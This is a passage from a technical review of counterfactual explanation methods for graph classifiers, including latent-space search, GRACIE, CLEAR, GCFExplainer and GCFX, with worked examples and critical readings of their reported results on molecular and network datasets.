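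| Method | AIDS: flips | AIDS: edits | Mutagenicity: flips | Mutagenicity: edits | NCI1: flips | NCI1: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random decoding | 0.83 | 63 | 0.52 | 65 | 0.49 | 60 |
| Nearest training graph | 0.33 | 19 | 0.44 | 28 | 0.58 | 41 |
| Mean of ten neighbours | 1.00 | 48 | 0.41 | 41 | 0.51 | 43 |
| Classifier-guided search | 0.98 | 36 | 0.92 | 51 | 1.00 | 53 |

The guided search is the only method that flips nearly every graph on all three datasets. The classifier's gradient helps on Mutagenicity and NCI1, where the other methods succeed about half the time. Hansen and colleagues also compared flip ratios among outputs that stayed within a given distance of the factual graph. The guided search had the highest ratio on those two datasets and was competitive on AIDS, so larger changes alone don't explain its higher flip ratio.

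The AIDS figures are less impressive than they look, because random decoding already flips 83% of the graphs. It also raises confidence in the target label by 0.83 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38. This would happen if the classifier confidently gave every random graph the same label and 83% of the test graphs had the other label. In that case, almost any move that damages the molecule would flip most of the dataset.

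The nearest-graph method picks training graphs by their true label, but the classifier may disagree with that label. Hansen and colleagues illustrate this problem with an invented set of triangles and squares, in which one misclassified square is the nearest neighbour of several triangles and so fails as a counterfactual for all of them. An easy fix would be to choose only among graphs to which the classifier gives the target label, which would bring the flip ratio to 1.00 by construction. The edit distances would also change, but they might still be below those of the guided search.

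Neighbour averaging can go wrong because the order of nodes is arbitrary. The previous section gave two codes that may belong to the same graph, (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.2, 1.0). Their average, (−0.15, 0.6, 0.25), need not be a code for that graph in any order. Unless the codes are first put in a common order, averaging ten molecules mixes numbers from unrelated atoms. This may explain the weaker results on Mutagenicity and NCI1. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the larger latent space there, with 50 dimensions instead of 30, may also be a reason.

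An average of 36 to 53 edits is a lot for molecules of at most 30 or 50 atoms, and many of these edits may come from the autoencoder rather than the search. On Mutagenicity, neighbour averaging moves the code by only 1.05 units on average, yet the decoded graph is 41 edits away. The guided search moves the code 3.63 units and adds about nine edits. The experiment never decodes the factual graph's code without moving it, so it cannot separate flips caused by the search from flips caused by poor reconstruction. Every explainer it tests also uses the autoencoder. Hansen and colleagues call the work preliminary and present it as a test of whether an autoencoder not trained for counterfactuals can produce them at all.

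### Searching in the other class's latent space

A single autoencoder for all graphs has no built-in notion of class, so the search depends on the classifier for direction. In 2024, Prenkaj, Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues, in *Unifying Evolution, Explanation, and Discernment*, proposed GRACIE, which trains one variational graph autoencoder per class. The two autoencoders can then act as a classifier themselves. GRACIE encodes and decodes a graph G with each of them and picks the class y with the lowest score

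S_y(G) = ½ ( E‖D_y(z) − G‖² / σ² + ‖F_y(G)‖² ) − log p(y)

The score adds up the reconstruction error, the squared length of the latent code and a correction for how common the class is, and the classifier picks the class with the lower score. Suppose σ = 1, so that the error and squared length each count by half. The class 0 autoencoder gives an error of 6 and a squared length of 2, which contribute 4 to its score, while the class 1 autoencoder gives 3 and 4, which contribute 3.5. If the classes are equally common, their corrections are equal and the classifier picks class 1. If class 0 makes up 80% of the graphs, the corrections are 0.22 for class 0 and 1.61 for class 1, so the totals become 4.22 and 5.11 and the classifier picks class 0.

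Prenkaj and colleagues justify this rule in their Proposition 1. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable class maximises log p(G|y) + log p(y). The evidence lower bound of the class y autoencoder approximates log p(G|y). When all the distributions are normal with fixed spreads, that bound reduces to the reconstruction error and the squared length of the latent code, plus a constant. The proposition assumes that the autoencoders can represent the true distribution of graphs, which can hold only approximately because a normal distribution around each entry of an adjacency matrix allows values other than 0 and 1.

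To find a counterfactual for a graph of class 0, GRACIE encodes it with the class 1 autoencoder and shrinks the code z to λz, where λ is between 0 and 1. Prenkaj and colleagues use λ = 0.5. For example, halving the code (2, −1) gives (1, −0.5) and reduces its squared length from 5 to 1.25. If the reconstruction error stays the same, the score for class 1 falls by 1.875, which means the shrunken code fits that class better. GRACIE then encodes the other graphs in the dataset with the same autoencoder and returns the ones whose codes are nearest to λz.

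The counterfactuals at this step are existing graphs, not decoded ones, so they follow the same rules as other real graphs. However, a counterfactual can never be closer to the input than the nearest graph in the collection. A chemist asking about an unusual molecule might get back one that shares little with it, and would then learn little from comparing them about which atoms mattered.

Prenkaj and colleagues designed GRACIE for graphs that change over time, such as networks of traders in which fraudsters adapt to detection. A classifier trained on the first snapshot goes out of date, so GRACIE uses it only at the start, to sort the graphs between the two autoencoders, one for each class. In later snapshots, GRACIE relies on its own scores and keeps retraining each autoencoder on the graphs and counterfactuals it assigns to that autoencoder's class. It then explains its own classification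 of the new data rather than the original classifier's decision.

The evaluation also judges a counterfactual by the true class of the returned graph, not by the output of a trained classifier. The figures below give the share of first-ranked counterfactuals that belong to the other class, averaged over all snapshots. The last column gives the share expected from picking graphs at random, calculated from the class shares in the first snapshot. If a fraction q of the graphs belongs to one class, a randomly picked graph differs in class from the factual graph with probability 2q(1 − q).

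| Dataset | GRACIE | Best rival | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic trees and cycles | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Co-authorship networks | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Bitcoin Alpha trust network | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Bitcoin OTC trust network | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Bonanza marketplace | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

GRACIE beats all five competing methods, including CLEAR, on every dataset. It outscores a random pick by about ten points on the synthetic graphs and Bitcoin Alpha and by seven on the co-authorship networks, but does slightly worse than a random pick on the other two datasets. These comparisons are rough because class shares may have shifted in later snapshots, but they suggest that every method did poorly on the task and that GRACIE's advantage is modest.

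Prenkaj and colleagues also report about 99% validity when GRACIE returns a set of counterfactuals and only one has to succeed. That standard is lenient, because ten graphs picked at random from the synthetic dataset would include at least one of the other class about 99.9% of the time.

On the co-authorship networks, a smaller shrinking factor λ moved the code nearer the centre of the other class and gave more valid counterfactuals, but they were further from the factual graph. A larger λ did the reverse. This trade-off would be expected from the score formula, since graphs near the centre are the most typical of their class and need not resemble the factual graph.

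GRACIE replaced DyGRACE, an earlier method by several of the same researchers. DyGRACE also learned the two classes separately, but it used a linear model to tell them apart, which fails when no straight boundary separates the classes' codes. It came second on the synthetic graphs. On Bonanza, it beat GRACIE in the first snapshot but then failed to adapt to later changes in the data. On Bitcoin OTC, the training set for its linear model needed more than 13 terabytes of memory.

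Shrinking a code is a move in a straight line towards the origin. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, choose better destinations. Their autoencoder, built for tabular data, learns several clusters of codes for each label that the classifier predicts. To explain an input with the code z, their method LAPACE moves towards the centre m of each cluster with the target label:

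z_τ = (1 − τ)z + τm, with τ rising from 0 to 1

The method decodes points along the path to a cluster centre, and the user can choose an early point close to the original or a later one more typical of the target label. It needs only the classifier's predictions, not gradients. Each centre can also be decoded in advance to check its label. This gives more assurance than gradient search in a latent space, which Jiang and colleagues note cannot guarantee a valid result. For graphs, the codes would need to be independent of node order, since otherwise the cluster centres would mix up unrelated atoms, as neighbour averaging does.

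### When the gradient goes flat

Gradient search stalls where the loss hardly changes as the code moves. Thresholding is one cause, which Gumbel-Softmax addresses but with fractional edges as a result. *Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues) describes another cause, which lies in the classifier. For example, a classifier trained on images of 3s and 8s has no examples of the images in between that are neither digit, so its output tends to jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within a narrow band and stay flat on either side.

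With a cross-entropy loss, the search can stall on the flat part beyond the jump, in the gap between the classes. If s is the classifier's final score before the sigmoid and p is the resulting probability of the target label, the derivative of −ln p with respect to s is p − 1. This derivative shrinks from −0.99 at p = 0.01 to −0.01 at p = 0.99, so the loss barely moves the search once it has crossed the jump. Encoding the images does not remove the problem, because the gap still exists in latent space, although it is narrower.

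Hansen and colleagues stop the search at the first flip, so it may end in such a gap. On Mutagenicity and NCI1, the classifier's confidence in the target label rose by only 0.42 and 0.34 on average, which is consistent with graphs that have barely crossed the boundary. A graph near the boundary is close to the factual graph, as a counterfactual should be, but it may be a poor example of the target class.

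The remedy of Theobald and colleagues is to train the classifier on latent codes instead of images. Its output then changes more gradually from one class to the other. Clarity averages the loss over an ensemble of M such classifiers, which makes the gradient less noisy, and adds a penalty on the distance from the starting code z:

L(z′) = (1/M) Σₘ ℓ( fₘ(z′), y* ) + λ‖z′ − z‖₁

The search continues until the average probability of the target label exceeds 0.99. Because the classifiers work on latent codes, the search uses the decoder only once, at the end, and runs about ten times as fast as REVISE.

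On handwritten digits, the latent classifier was 98% accurate, compared with 99% for one trained on images. Clarity's counterfactual digits looked cleaner than those of the other methods, including a version of REVISE that used an ensemble of image classifiers. The ensemble was only slightly better than ordinary REVISE, so most of Clarity's gain seems to come from training in latent space. This evidence is thin, because it consists of a few rows of images and Theobald and colleagues chose λ for each method by looking at the results.

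Clarity also cannot explain an existing classifier that takes images as input, which is a more important limit for explanation. It can only explain a new classifier that the user builds on top of the encoder.

The same bargain has now reached graphs. Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, train an encoder, a decoder and a classifier together in a system called GCSGNN. It does not search for each graph separately. During training it learns a few edits that should work for many graphs, each consisting of a short list of positions in the code and new values for them. If an edit puts 0.9 and −0.6 in positions 2 and 4, the code (0.8, −0.3, 1.1, 0.2) becomes (0.8, 0.9, 1.1, −0.6). In matrix form,

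ĥ = (I − MMᵀ)h + Ms

where h is the original code, M selects the positions and s holds the new values.

The loss for the flip applies the classifier directly to the edited code, so the gradient does not have to pass through a discrete graph. For the final test, GCSGNN decodes the edited code into a graph, encodes that graph again and classifies it. This is stricter than classifying the edited code directly, because it counts only flips that remain after decoding.

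On three molecule datasets, the learned edits flipped 80%, 94% and 99.8% of the graphs with the undesired label, counting a graph as flipped if at least one edit worked. The 80% was on the AIDS dataset, where the best of six other methods flipped 2.8%. The AIDS results varied across five runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The edits also changed the graphs more than several of the other methods did. On AIDS, the squared difference between factual and counterfactual graphs averaged 16.3, compared with 8.1 for the few graphs that the next best method could flip.

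The classifier that produces these flips was trained to respond to the edits. When Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier before the counterfactual parts, coverage fell more than in any other variant they tried, which they take as a reason for joint training. The drop also means that the high figures do not carry over to classifiers that someone else has already trained, which are the kind explainers are usually applied to.

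### Straight steps in a curved space

A gradient step treats all directions in latent space as equally long, but how much a step of a given length changes the decoder's output depends on its direction and starting point. In the three-node example, at a = −1, moving node 3's code a small distance sideways changes the edge probabilities 3.7 times as much as moving it the same distance upwards. At a = −4, a small sideways step has about one-sixtieth of the effect it has at a = −1.

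Pegios and colleagues correct for this by measuring a step by how much it changes the decoder's output. Let J be the Jacobian of the decoder, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each coordinate of the code. A small step dz changes the output by J dz, whose squared length is dzᵀJᵀJ dz. The matrix JᵀJ, which varies across the latent space, therefore defines the length of a small step at each point. Such a rule is called a Riemannian metric.

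The decoder in their method outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each feature, and the metric includes both:

M(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

They build the spread so that it is small near the codes of training examples and grows away from them. Where it grows, steps become long, and leaving the data becomes expensive. The search then moves by

z′ = z − η r/‖r‖, with r = M(z)⁻¹∇ℓ

Multiplying by the inverse of M shortens the step in directions where the output changes quickly and lengthens it in directions where the output changes slowly. Dividing by ‖r‖ gives every step the same length η in the latent code, so the search keeps moving even where the gradient is small. A second version of the metric also includes the classifier's last hidden layer. This lengthens steps near the decision boundary and is meant to smooth the path across it.

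On census records, where the task is to predict an income above $50,000, ordinary gradient steps flipped 99% of cases within 50 steps, compared with 70% for the Riemannian search and 67% for the version with the classifier. After 150 steps, both of the latter reached 97%. Their counterfactuals changed the records about half as much in total (1.80 and 1.83 against 3.65) and were much closer to real records, at an average distance of 0.05 from the nearest one instead of 0.41. The correction thus makes the counterfactuals more realistic but requires more steps, so a search with a tight step limit would leave more decisions unflipped.

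The choice of metric remains open. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that a flat or badly matched geometry can lead to unrealistic images or adversarial examples. They derive their metric from the features of robust vision models, so that distances agree better with human perception. Their method then follows geodesics, the shortest paths under that metric. On three image datasets, it outperformed the alternatives they tested.

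Chemists have no equally obvious source of such a metric for molecules, and the evidence for the methods of Pegios and colleagues and Zaher and colleagues comes only from tabular data and images. The decoder-based metric of Pegios and colleagues could in principle work with the graph search of Hansen and colleagues. For molecules of up to 50 atoms, the Jacobian of the adjacency matrix has at most 2,500 × 50 entries, few enough to compute at each step. But the metric assumes that outputs vary continuously, and it would measure changes in edge probabilities. A step that raises the probability of one bond from 0.49 to 0.51 would count as very short, although it changes the molecule.

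## How can an autoencoder be trained to output counterfactuals directly?

A search in latent space starts from scratch for every graph. The alternative is to train a network on many graphs to output counterfactuals, so that a new graph needs only one pass through the network. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* calls this amortised inference because one training run replaces a separate optimisation for each input.

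The design comes from work on tabular data. In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) wanted a generator that could adapt quickly to users' feedback about which counterfactuals were feasible. This is difficult if every counterfactual requires a new optimisation, so they built a variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder both receive the target label along with their usual input. Ma and colleagues applied the same idea to graphs in *CLEAR*.

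### Putting the flip into the loss

CLEAR's encoder passes messages between neighbouring nodes once, pools the node vectors and produces a distribution over a single 32-number code for the whole graph. The decoder turns that code and the target label y* into a table of node features and a table of edge probabilities. Because the decoder outputs nodes in its own order, CLEAR also needs a matching step like GraphVAE's.

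Ma and colleagues start from an evidence lower bound:

ln p(G′|G, y*) ≥ E_q[ ln p(G′|z, y*, G) ] − KL( q(z|G, y*) ‖ p(z|G, y*) )

It has the same form as the bound for an ordinary autoencoder, but G′ is now a counterfactual graph. An ordinary autoencoder can compute the first term on the right because the correct output is simply the input. Here the correct output would be the right counterfactual for G, and no dataset records which counterfactual belongs to which molecule. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the term with the two properties that a counterfactual should have, which gives the loss

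L = E_q[ d(G, G′) + α·ℓ( f(G′), y* ) ] + KL( q(z|G, y*) ‖ p(z|G, y*) )

The distance d is the cross-entropy between the two sets of edges plus a weighted Euclidean distance between the node features. The prediction loss ℓ is large when the classifier gives the target label a low probability, and α is set to 5. After the substitution, the loss is the usual sum of a prediction loss and a distance, averaged over the training graphs, plus a term that regularizes the codes. It no longer bounds the likelihood of any observed graph.

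A small network learns the mean and spread of the prior in that last term from the target label. This prior replaces the usual standard normal distribution and gives each label its own region of the latent space. If the pull towards that region were too strong, it would cause posterior collapse, and all graphs with the same target label would then get nearly the same counterfactual.

The decoder outputs a probability for each edge, and CLEAR then draws each edge at random with that probability. The three-node graph from the earlier sections shows how the loss sets these probabilities. The factual graph has only the edge 1–2, the target label is "triangle", and the classifier multiplies the three edge values. If the decoder gives edge 1–3 the probability p, the distance contributes −ln(1 − p) and the prediction loss contributes −α ln p. Their sum is smallest at

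p = α / (1 + α)

The same holds for edge 2–3, while the probability of edge 1–2 goes to 1. With α = 1, both new edges end up at 0.5, and a random draw is a triangle 25% of the time. With α = 5, they end up at 0.83, and a draw is a triangle 69% of the time, so even a perfectly trained generator would miss the target label in 31% of draws. Selecting every edge with a probability above 0.5, instead of drawing at random, would give a triangle every time.

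### A black box that needs a gradient

Ma and colleagues say that the classifier can be a black box with an unknown structure, and that they need only its predictions. Training by gradient descent needs more than that. If θ stands for the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂θ = ∂ℓ/∂f · ∂f/∂G′ · ∂G′/∂θ

The middle factor describes how a small change in the graph affects the classifier's output, and predictions alone do not provide it. A method for real black boxes has to estimate this factor, train a stand-in classifier, or learn without the classifier's gradients.

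The appendix to *CLEAR* describes none of these. The classifier in the experiments is a graph neural network with three convolution layers, and the simplest reading is that the gradient passes directly through them. The gradient must have reached the generator, because validity fell sharply when Ma and colleagues removed the prediction loss. The classifier also probably received fractional edges during training, since drawing edges at random blocks the gradient. The term "black box" thus applies to how CLEAR can be used after training, when it no longer needs the classifier. Training it for a commercial toxicity model that returns only a label would require an additional technique.

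Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Global Human-guided Counterfactual Explanations for Molecular Properties via Reinforcement Learning*, show what such a device can look like. Their method, RLHEX, starts from an existing molecule autoencoder, which builds molecules out of frequent fragments, and leaves its weights unchanged. A small added network, the adapter, looks at the input molecule and shifts the mean of its latent distribution before decoding. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes shifts that lead to high-scoring molecules more likely. The score of a generated molecule C is

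score(C) = I(C) · [ p_f(C) + 10·cov(C) ]

where I(C) is 1 if RDKit finds no chemical error and 0 otherwise, p_f(C) is the classifier's probability for the target label, and cov(C) is the share of input molecules that lie close to C. The algorithm needs the value of p_f but not its gradient. An explanation for another classifier would require a new adapter but not a new autoencoder, whereas CLEAR would have to train its whole generator again.

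### An extra variable to recover causes

CLEAR is also designed to keep counterfactuals consistent with causal relations in the data. Ma and colleagues give the example of a research team whose grant application fails. A counterfactual might add collaborations between team members. If more collaboration improves the team's culture, the counterfactual should change the culture too, even if culture doesn't affect the classifier's prediction.

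Data alone usually cannot reveal such relations, because different causal models can produce the same distribution. CLEAR therefore gives the encoder and the prior an additional observed variable S, such as a time index, which carries information about the hidden causes. The method rests on the assumption that the latent coordinates are independent of one another once S is known:

p(z|S) = p(z₁|S) · p(z₂|S) · … · p(z_n|S)

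Ma and colleagues built the synthetic dataset Community to test this, and it shows what S is meant to do. Each graph consists of two groups of ten nodes. Each pair of nodes within the first group has an edge with probability p₁, and each pair within the second has one with probability p₂. The second probability is p₂ = −0.15·p₁ + U, limited to values between 0 and 1, where U is a hidden cause. S takes one of ten values, each of which restricts U to an interval of width 0.085. If S is 4, for example, U lies between 0.49 and 0.575. With U = 0.53, lowering p₁ from 0.8 to 0.2 should raise p₂ from 0.41 to 0.50. Given S, a generator can infer U fairly precisely and hold it fixed while changing the first group.

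The theory behind this idea comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden sources from observed mixtures. Its results apply to models fitted to observed data through a smooth, invertible transformation. CLEAR's loss no longer fits the model to observed data, and pooling a graph into 32 numbers is not invertible, so the theory motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it finds the right causes. Ma and colleagues call it an initial exploration. The user also has to find a suitable S. S was built into the Community data, but a collection of molecules may have nothing comparable.

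### What CLEAR achieved in 2022

Ma and colleagues tested CLEAR on Community and on two datasets of real graphs with invented labels. Ogbg-molhiv contains molecules from HIV research, but the label depends on the average of random numbers assigned to the atoms. IMDB-M contains networks of actors who have appeared in films together, and the label depends on the actors' average number of connections. The researchers also added an artificial causal relation to both datasets.

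The published formula would make the molecule labels almost as random as a coin toss. The average of about 20 random numbers is usually close to 0.5, and the sigmoid in the formula turns averages near 0.5 into probabilities near one half. But the classifier was 90% accurate, so the actual labels must have depended more strongly on the average.

The table compares CLEAR with CF-GNNExplainer, adapted to whole graphs, and with a baseline that deletes random edges until the label changes or 150 steps have passed. Structural proximity is the share of correct entries in the adjacency matrix. The causality score is the share of counterfactuals in which the second variable changes in the direction the causal relation requires.

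| Dataset | Method | Validity | Structural proximity | Causality | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | CLEAR | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Community | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 25.1 |
| Community | Random deletion | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Ogbg-molhiv | CLEAR | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Ogbg-molhiv | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 27.9 |
| Ogbg-molhiv | Random deletion | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
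| IMDB-M | CLEAR | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| IMDB-M | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 22.2 |
| IMDB-M | Random deletion | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Speed is the clearest gain. CLEAR is more than 2,000 times as fast per graph as CF-GNNExplainer, with a similar speedup over MEG, a reinforcement learning method that took 22 to 27 seconds. These times exclude CLEAR's training, which takes 1,000 passes through the training data.

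CLEAR's lead in validity is smaller than it looks. CLEAR beats CF-GNNExplainer by four points on Community and one point on IMDB-M, in a comparison on only 20 test graphs, although Ma and colleagues repeated it ten times. On the molecules CLEAR leads by 44 points, but there the label depends only on a node feature. CF-GNNExplainer deletes edges and cannot change that feature, so it had little chance of flipping the label. The 44-point lead shows that editing features helps, but it is little evidence of how well CLEAR edits bonds.

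The proximity scores are harder to defend. In Community, every graph has 20 nodes and the average graph has 45 edges. A score of 0.77 means that about 46 pairs of nodes differ between the factual and the counterfactual graph, so CLEAR changes about as many edges as the graph contains. Deleting every edge would score 0.775. Most entries of the adjacency matrices are zeros, so a high score does not mean that few edges changed. Random deletion scored at least as high as CLEAR on all three datasets. CLEAR's Community counterfactuals do, however, keep a moderate number of edges and lie near the decision boundary.

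A change in a random direction would satisfy the causal relation about half the time, and random additions and deletions scored 0.52, 0.46 and 0.43 on causality. CLEAR does better, but still moves the second variable the wrong way in roughly a third of cases. The other methods score very low on Community because deleting edges throughout a graph makes both groups sparser, while the relation requires one to become denser as the other becomes sparser.

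Removing S from CLEAR lowered its causality score. Removing a distance term lowered proximity, and also lowered causality when the causal relation involved the property that the term kept close to the input. On Community, for instance, removing the distance between edges lowered both scores. Some of the causal consistency therefore comes from staying close to the input. When the classifier ignores the second variable, as in the grant example, causal consistency also adds edits that don't help explain the classifier's decision.

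### A few counterfactuals for the whole classifier

CLEAR gives a chemist with 4,000 molecules at least 4,000 counterfactuals, and leaves the chemist to work out what they have in common. Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, look instead for a small set 𝒞 of counterfactual graphs that can serve a whole dataset 𝒢. Every graph in 𝒞 has the target label, and each input graph uses the nearest one as its counterfactual. They judge the set by its coverage, the share of input graphs that have a counterfactual within a distance θ:

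coverage(𝒞) = |{ G ∈ 𝒢 : min over C ∈ 𝒞 of d(G, C) ≤ θ }| / |𝒢|

Cost is the mean or median distance from an input graph to its nearest counterfactual, over all input graphs, including those not covered. Huang and colleagues calculate this distance, d, by dividing the graph edit distance by the total number of nodes and edges in the two graphs. Two mutagenicity compounds of average size have about 122 nodes and edges in total, so θ = 0.1 allows 12 edits.

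GCFExplainer searches by a random walk in which each step makes one edit to a graph. The walk is more likely to move to graphs that the classifier gives the target label and that are close to many inputs. It is also more likely to return to graphs it has already visited, so it settles on a few representative graphs in each region. Occasionally it jumps back to an input graph, usually one that few candidates cover so far.

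A greedy procedure then picks the final set from the most visited graphs, each time adding the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. Suppose three candidates cover the inputs {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}, and the set may contain two graphs. The procedure takes the first candidate and then either of the others, covering five inputs, although the second and third together would cover all six. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but the greedy procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage with the same candidates.

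With ten counterfactuals, GCFExplainer covered 37% of the mutagenicity compounds, 28% of NCI1 and 15% of AIDS. Ten real graphs with the target label, picked by the same greedy procedure, covered 29%, 17% and 0.4%. In one example from AIDS, local explainers deleted two bonds from each of four inactive molecules, in different places each time. GCFExplainer found one graph within four edits of all four molecules. It contains an aldehyde group where the molecules have ketones or ethers, so a chemist has a single pattern to consider.

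### GCFX and its codebook

GCFExplainer's walk searches around one particular set of graphs. In *GCFX*, Hu and Liu replace it with a trained generator, VQ-CFX, which can also produce counterfactuals for graphs outside that set. VQ-CFX has two encoders with the same architecture. Both take the same nodes and edges as input, but the factual encoder also receives the graph's original label, while the counterfactual encoder receives the target label. The factual encoder produces codes for reconstructing the input, and the counterfactual encoder produces codes for generating the counterfactual.

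Each node keeps its own code, since nothing pools them into one vector. VQ-CFX then replaces every code z with the nearest vector from a learned codebook 𝓑 of 1,024 entries:

z_q = argmin over e ∈ 𝓑 of ‖z − e‖

The encoder passes messages through four layers, so a codebook entry can represent a recurring local pattern, such as a carbon in a certain kind of ring. If the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the code (0.9, 0.2) is 0.22 away from the first and 1.20 from the second, so the decoder receives (1, 0). The codebook replaces the normal prior and the divergence term, so VQ-CFX is no longer variational in the strict sense, but its codes also cannot all collapse towards that prior. Having only 1,024 entries is not a tight restriction, because 24 nodes can have 2²⁴⁰ combinations of them.

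Like thresholding, choosing the nearest entry blocks the gradient. VQ-CFX gets round this with a straight-through estimator:

z* = z + sg[z_q] − sg[z]

Here sg means that training treats the bracketed value as a constant. In the forward pass, z cancels, so the decoder receives z_q. Only the first z carries a gradient in the backward pass, so the gradient reaches the encoder as if no replacement had happened. If moving (1, 0) in some direction would lower the loss, training moves (0.9, 0.2) in that direction instead. The output for this node does not change until its code comes closer to another entry.

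The decoder starts from these codes, the label and random noise for every possible edge. In each of four rounds, it updates every possible edge from its two end nodes, then updates every node from all the others and the edges to them. This message passing lets the decoder coordinate possible bonds before the final choice, which GraphVAE could not do because it drew each bond independently. Coordinating them makes legal molecules more likely but does not enforce valence.

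Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α₁·L_px + α₂·L_cf + α₃·L_vq

The proximity loss L_px compares the node features and edges of the input with those of its reconstruction and those of the counterfactual. Hu and Liu subtract a small allowance from the counterfactual term, so the counterfactual can differ slightly from the input without penalty. The counterfactual loss L_cf is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the target label. The quantisation loss L_vq draws the codes and the codebook entries towards each other. Unlike CLEAR's decoder, this one is also trained to reconstruct the input, which gives it examples of real graphs to reproduce exactly.

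After training, VQ-CFX generates several candidates for each input graph by sampling the edges repeatedly. A procedure like GCFExplainer's then selects 50 of them for each molecular dataset. It picks the first candidate by a score that combines the classifier's confidence, coverage and the use of frequent codebook entries, and the rest by how much coverage they add.

### Planted motifs and molecules

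Hu and Liu built a dataset called P5Motif in which they know what determines the label. Each of its 12,000 graphs consists of a random tree with 5 to 20 nodes attached to a five-node pattern (motif). In the first class, the motif is one of six fixed patterns. In the second, it is one of those patterns with edges or node types changed. The tree does not affect the label, so any edit to it is unnecessary. The classifier labels 99.6% of these graphs correctly, so it has presumably learned to recognise the motifs.

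For one graph with a simple motif, GCFExplainer found a counterfactual with a single edit and a cost of 0.04, while GCFX's counterfactual had a cost of 0.07. For a graph with a more complicated motif, the cost was 0.08 for GCFX and 0.12 for GCFExplainer, partly because GCFExplainer's walk also edited the tree. Two graphs are weak evidence, and Hu and Liu do not report how many edits fall inside the motif across the dataset, although the dataset would allow them to count this.

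They report overall results on P5Motif and three molecular datasets. Their "validity", which the table calls the confidence ratio, is the classifier's probability for the desired label divided by its highest probability for any other label, capped at 1.5 and averaged over the chosen counterfactuals. It is therefore different from the share of graphs whose predicted label flips.

| Dataset | Coverage: GCFX | Coverage: GCFExplainer | Cost: GCFX | Cost: GCFExplainer | Confidence ratio: GCFX | Confidence ratio: GCFExplainer |
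|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif | 41.3% | 33.2% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| Mutagenicity | 59.8% | 53.3% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| AIDS | 31.9% | 27.3% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| BBBP | 29.9% | 28.8% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

GCFX covers more graphs on every dataset, but the difference on BBBP is one point, and Hu and Liu give no figures for variation between runs. GCFExplainer has a lower cost on all three molecular datasets. For mutagenicity compounds of average size, GCFX's cost of 0.19 corresponds to about 23 edits and GCFExplainer's 0.15 to about 18. GCFX can have higher coverage and a higher cost because the cost includes uncovered graphs, whose nearest counterfactual may be far away. CLEAR, with the same greedy selection added, has lower coverage and a higher cost than both.

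The confidence ratio does not measure how many of the chosen graphs have the target label. GCFX's ratio of 1.15 on AIDS would result if 70% of the graphs reached the cap of 1.5 and the other 30% kept the original label with a ratio of one third. Coverage has the same problem because its formula measures only distance, so an input near a failed counterfactual counts as covered unless the failures are removed first.

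Coverage also depends heavily on each study's setup, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing methods within one study. GCFExplainer's coverage on the AIDS dataset is 15% in its original evaluation and 27% in Hu and Liu's, which allows 50 counterfactuals instead of ten and does not state the distance threshold. Wang and colleagues report 65% for GCFExplainer with ten counterfactuals, using the Tanimoto index and accepting distances up to 0.87. If the distance is one minus the index, as is usual, a molecule counts as covered by a counterfactual with a similarity of only 0.13. RLHEX's 82% on AIDS was measured with the same threshold. Zheng and colleagues set no distance limit, yet they found only 2.8% for GCFExplainer, on a classifier they had trained together with their own explainer.

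Wang and colleagues' results also give a rough estimate of how much training a generator improves on search. They ran simulated annealing, a trial-and-error search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, with the same frozen autoencoder and score as RLHEX. It covered 76% of the AIDS dataset, 89% of the mutagenicity compounds and 87% of a set of polar and non-polar molecules. With the trained adapter, coverage was 82%, 91% and 90%. On the last two datasets, most of the performance evidently comes from the autoencoder and the score.

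### Speed without a guarantee for each graph

Training lowers the average loss over many graphs, but the generator can still fail on individual graphs even when that average is low. It produces its output in one pass and returns it whether or not the label has changed. A search can also fail, but it queries the classifier on the specific graph and keeps adjusting. The user can check the generator's output with one call to the classifier, but a failed check doesn't show what to change.

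Drawing again may help if the first draw fails to flip the label. If each draw flips the label with probability 0.69, as in the three-node example, and the draws are independent, three draws all fail only 3% of the time. In practice, draws probably fail repeatedly on the same graphs, especially those unlike the training data, and more draws from the same distribution would then help much less.

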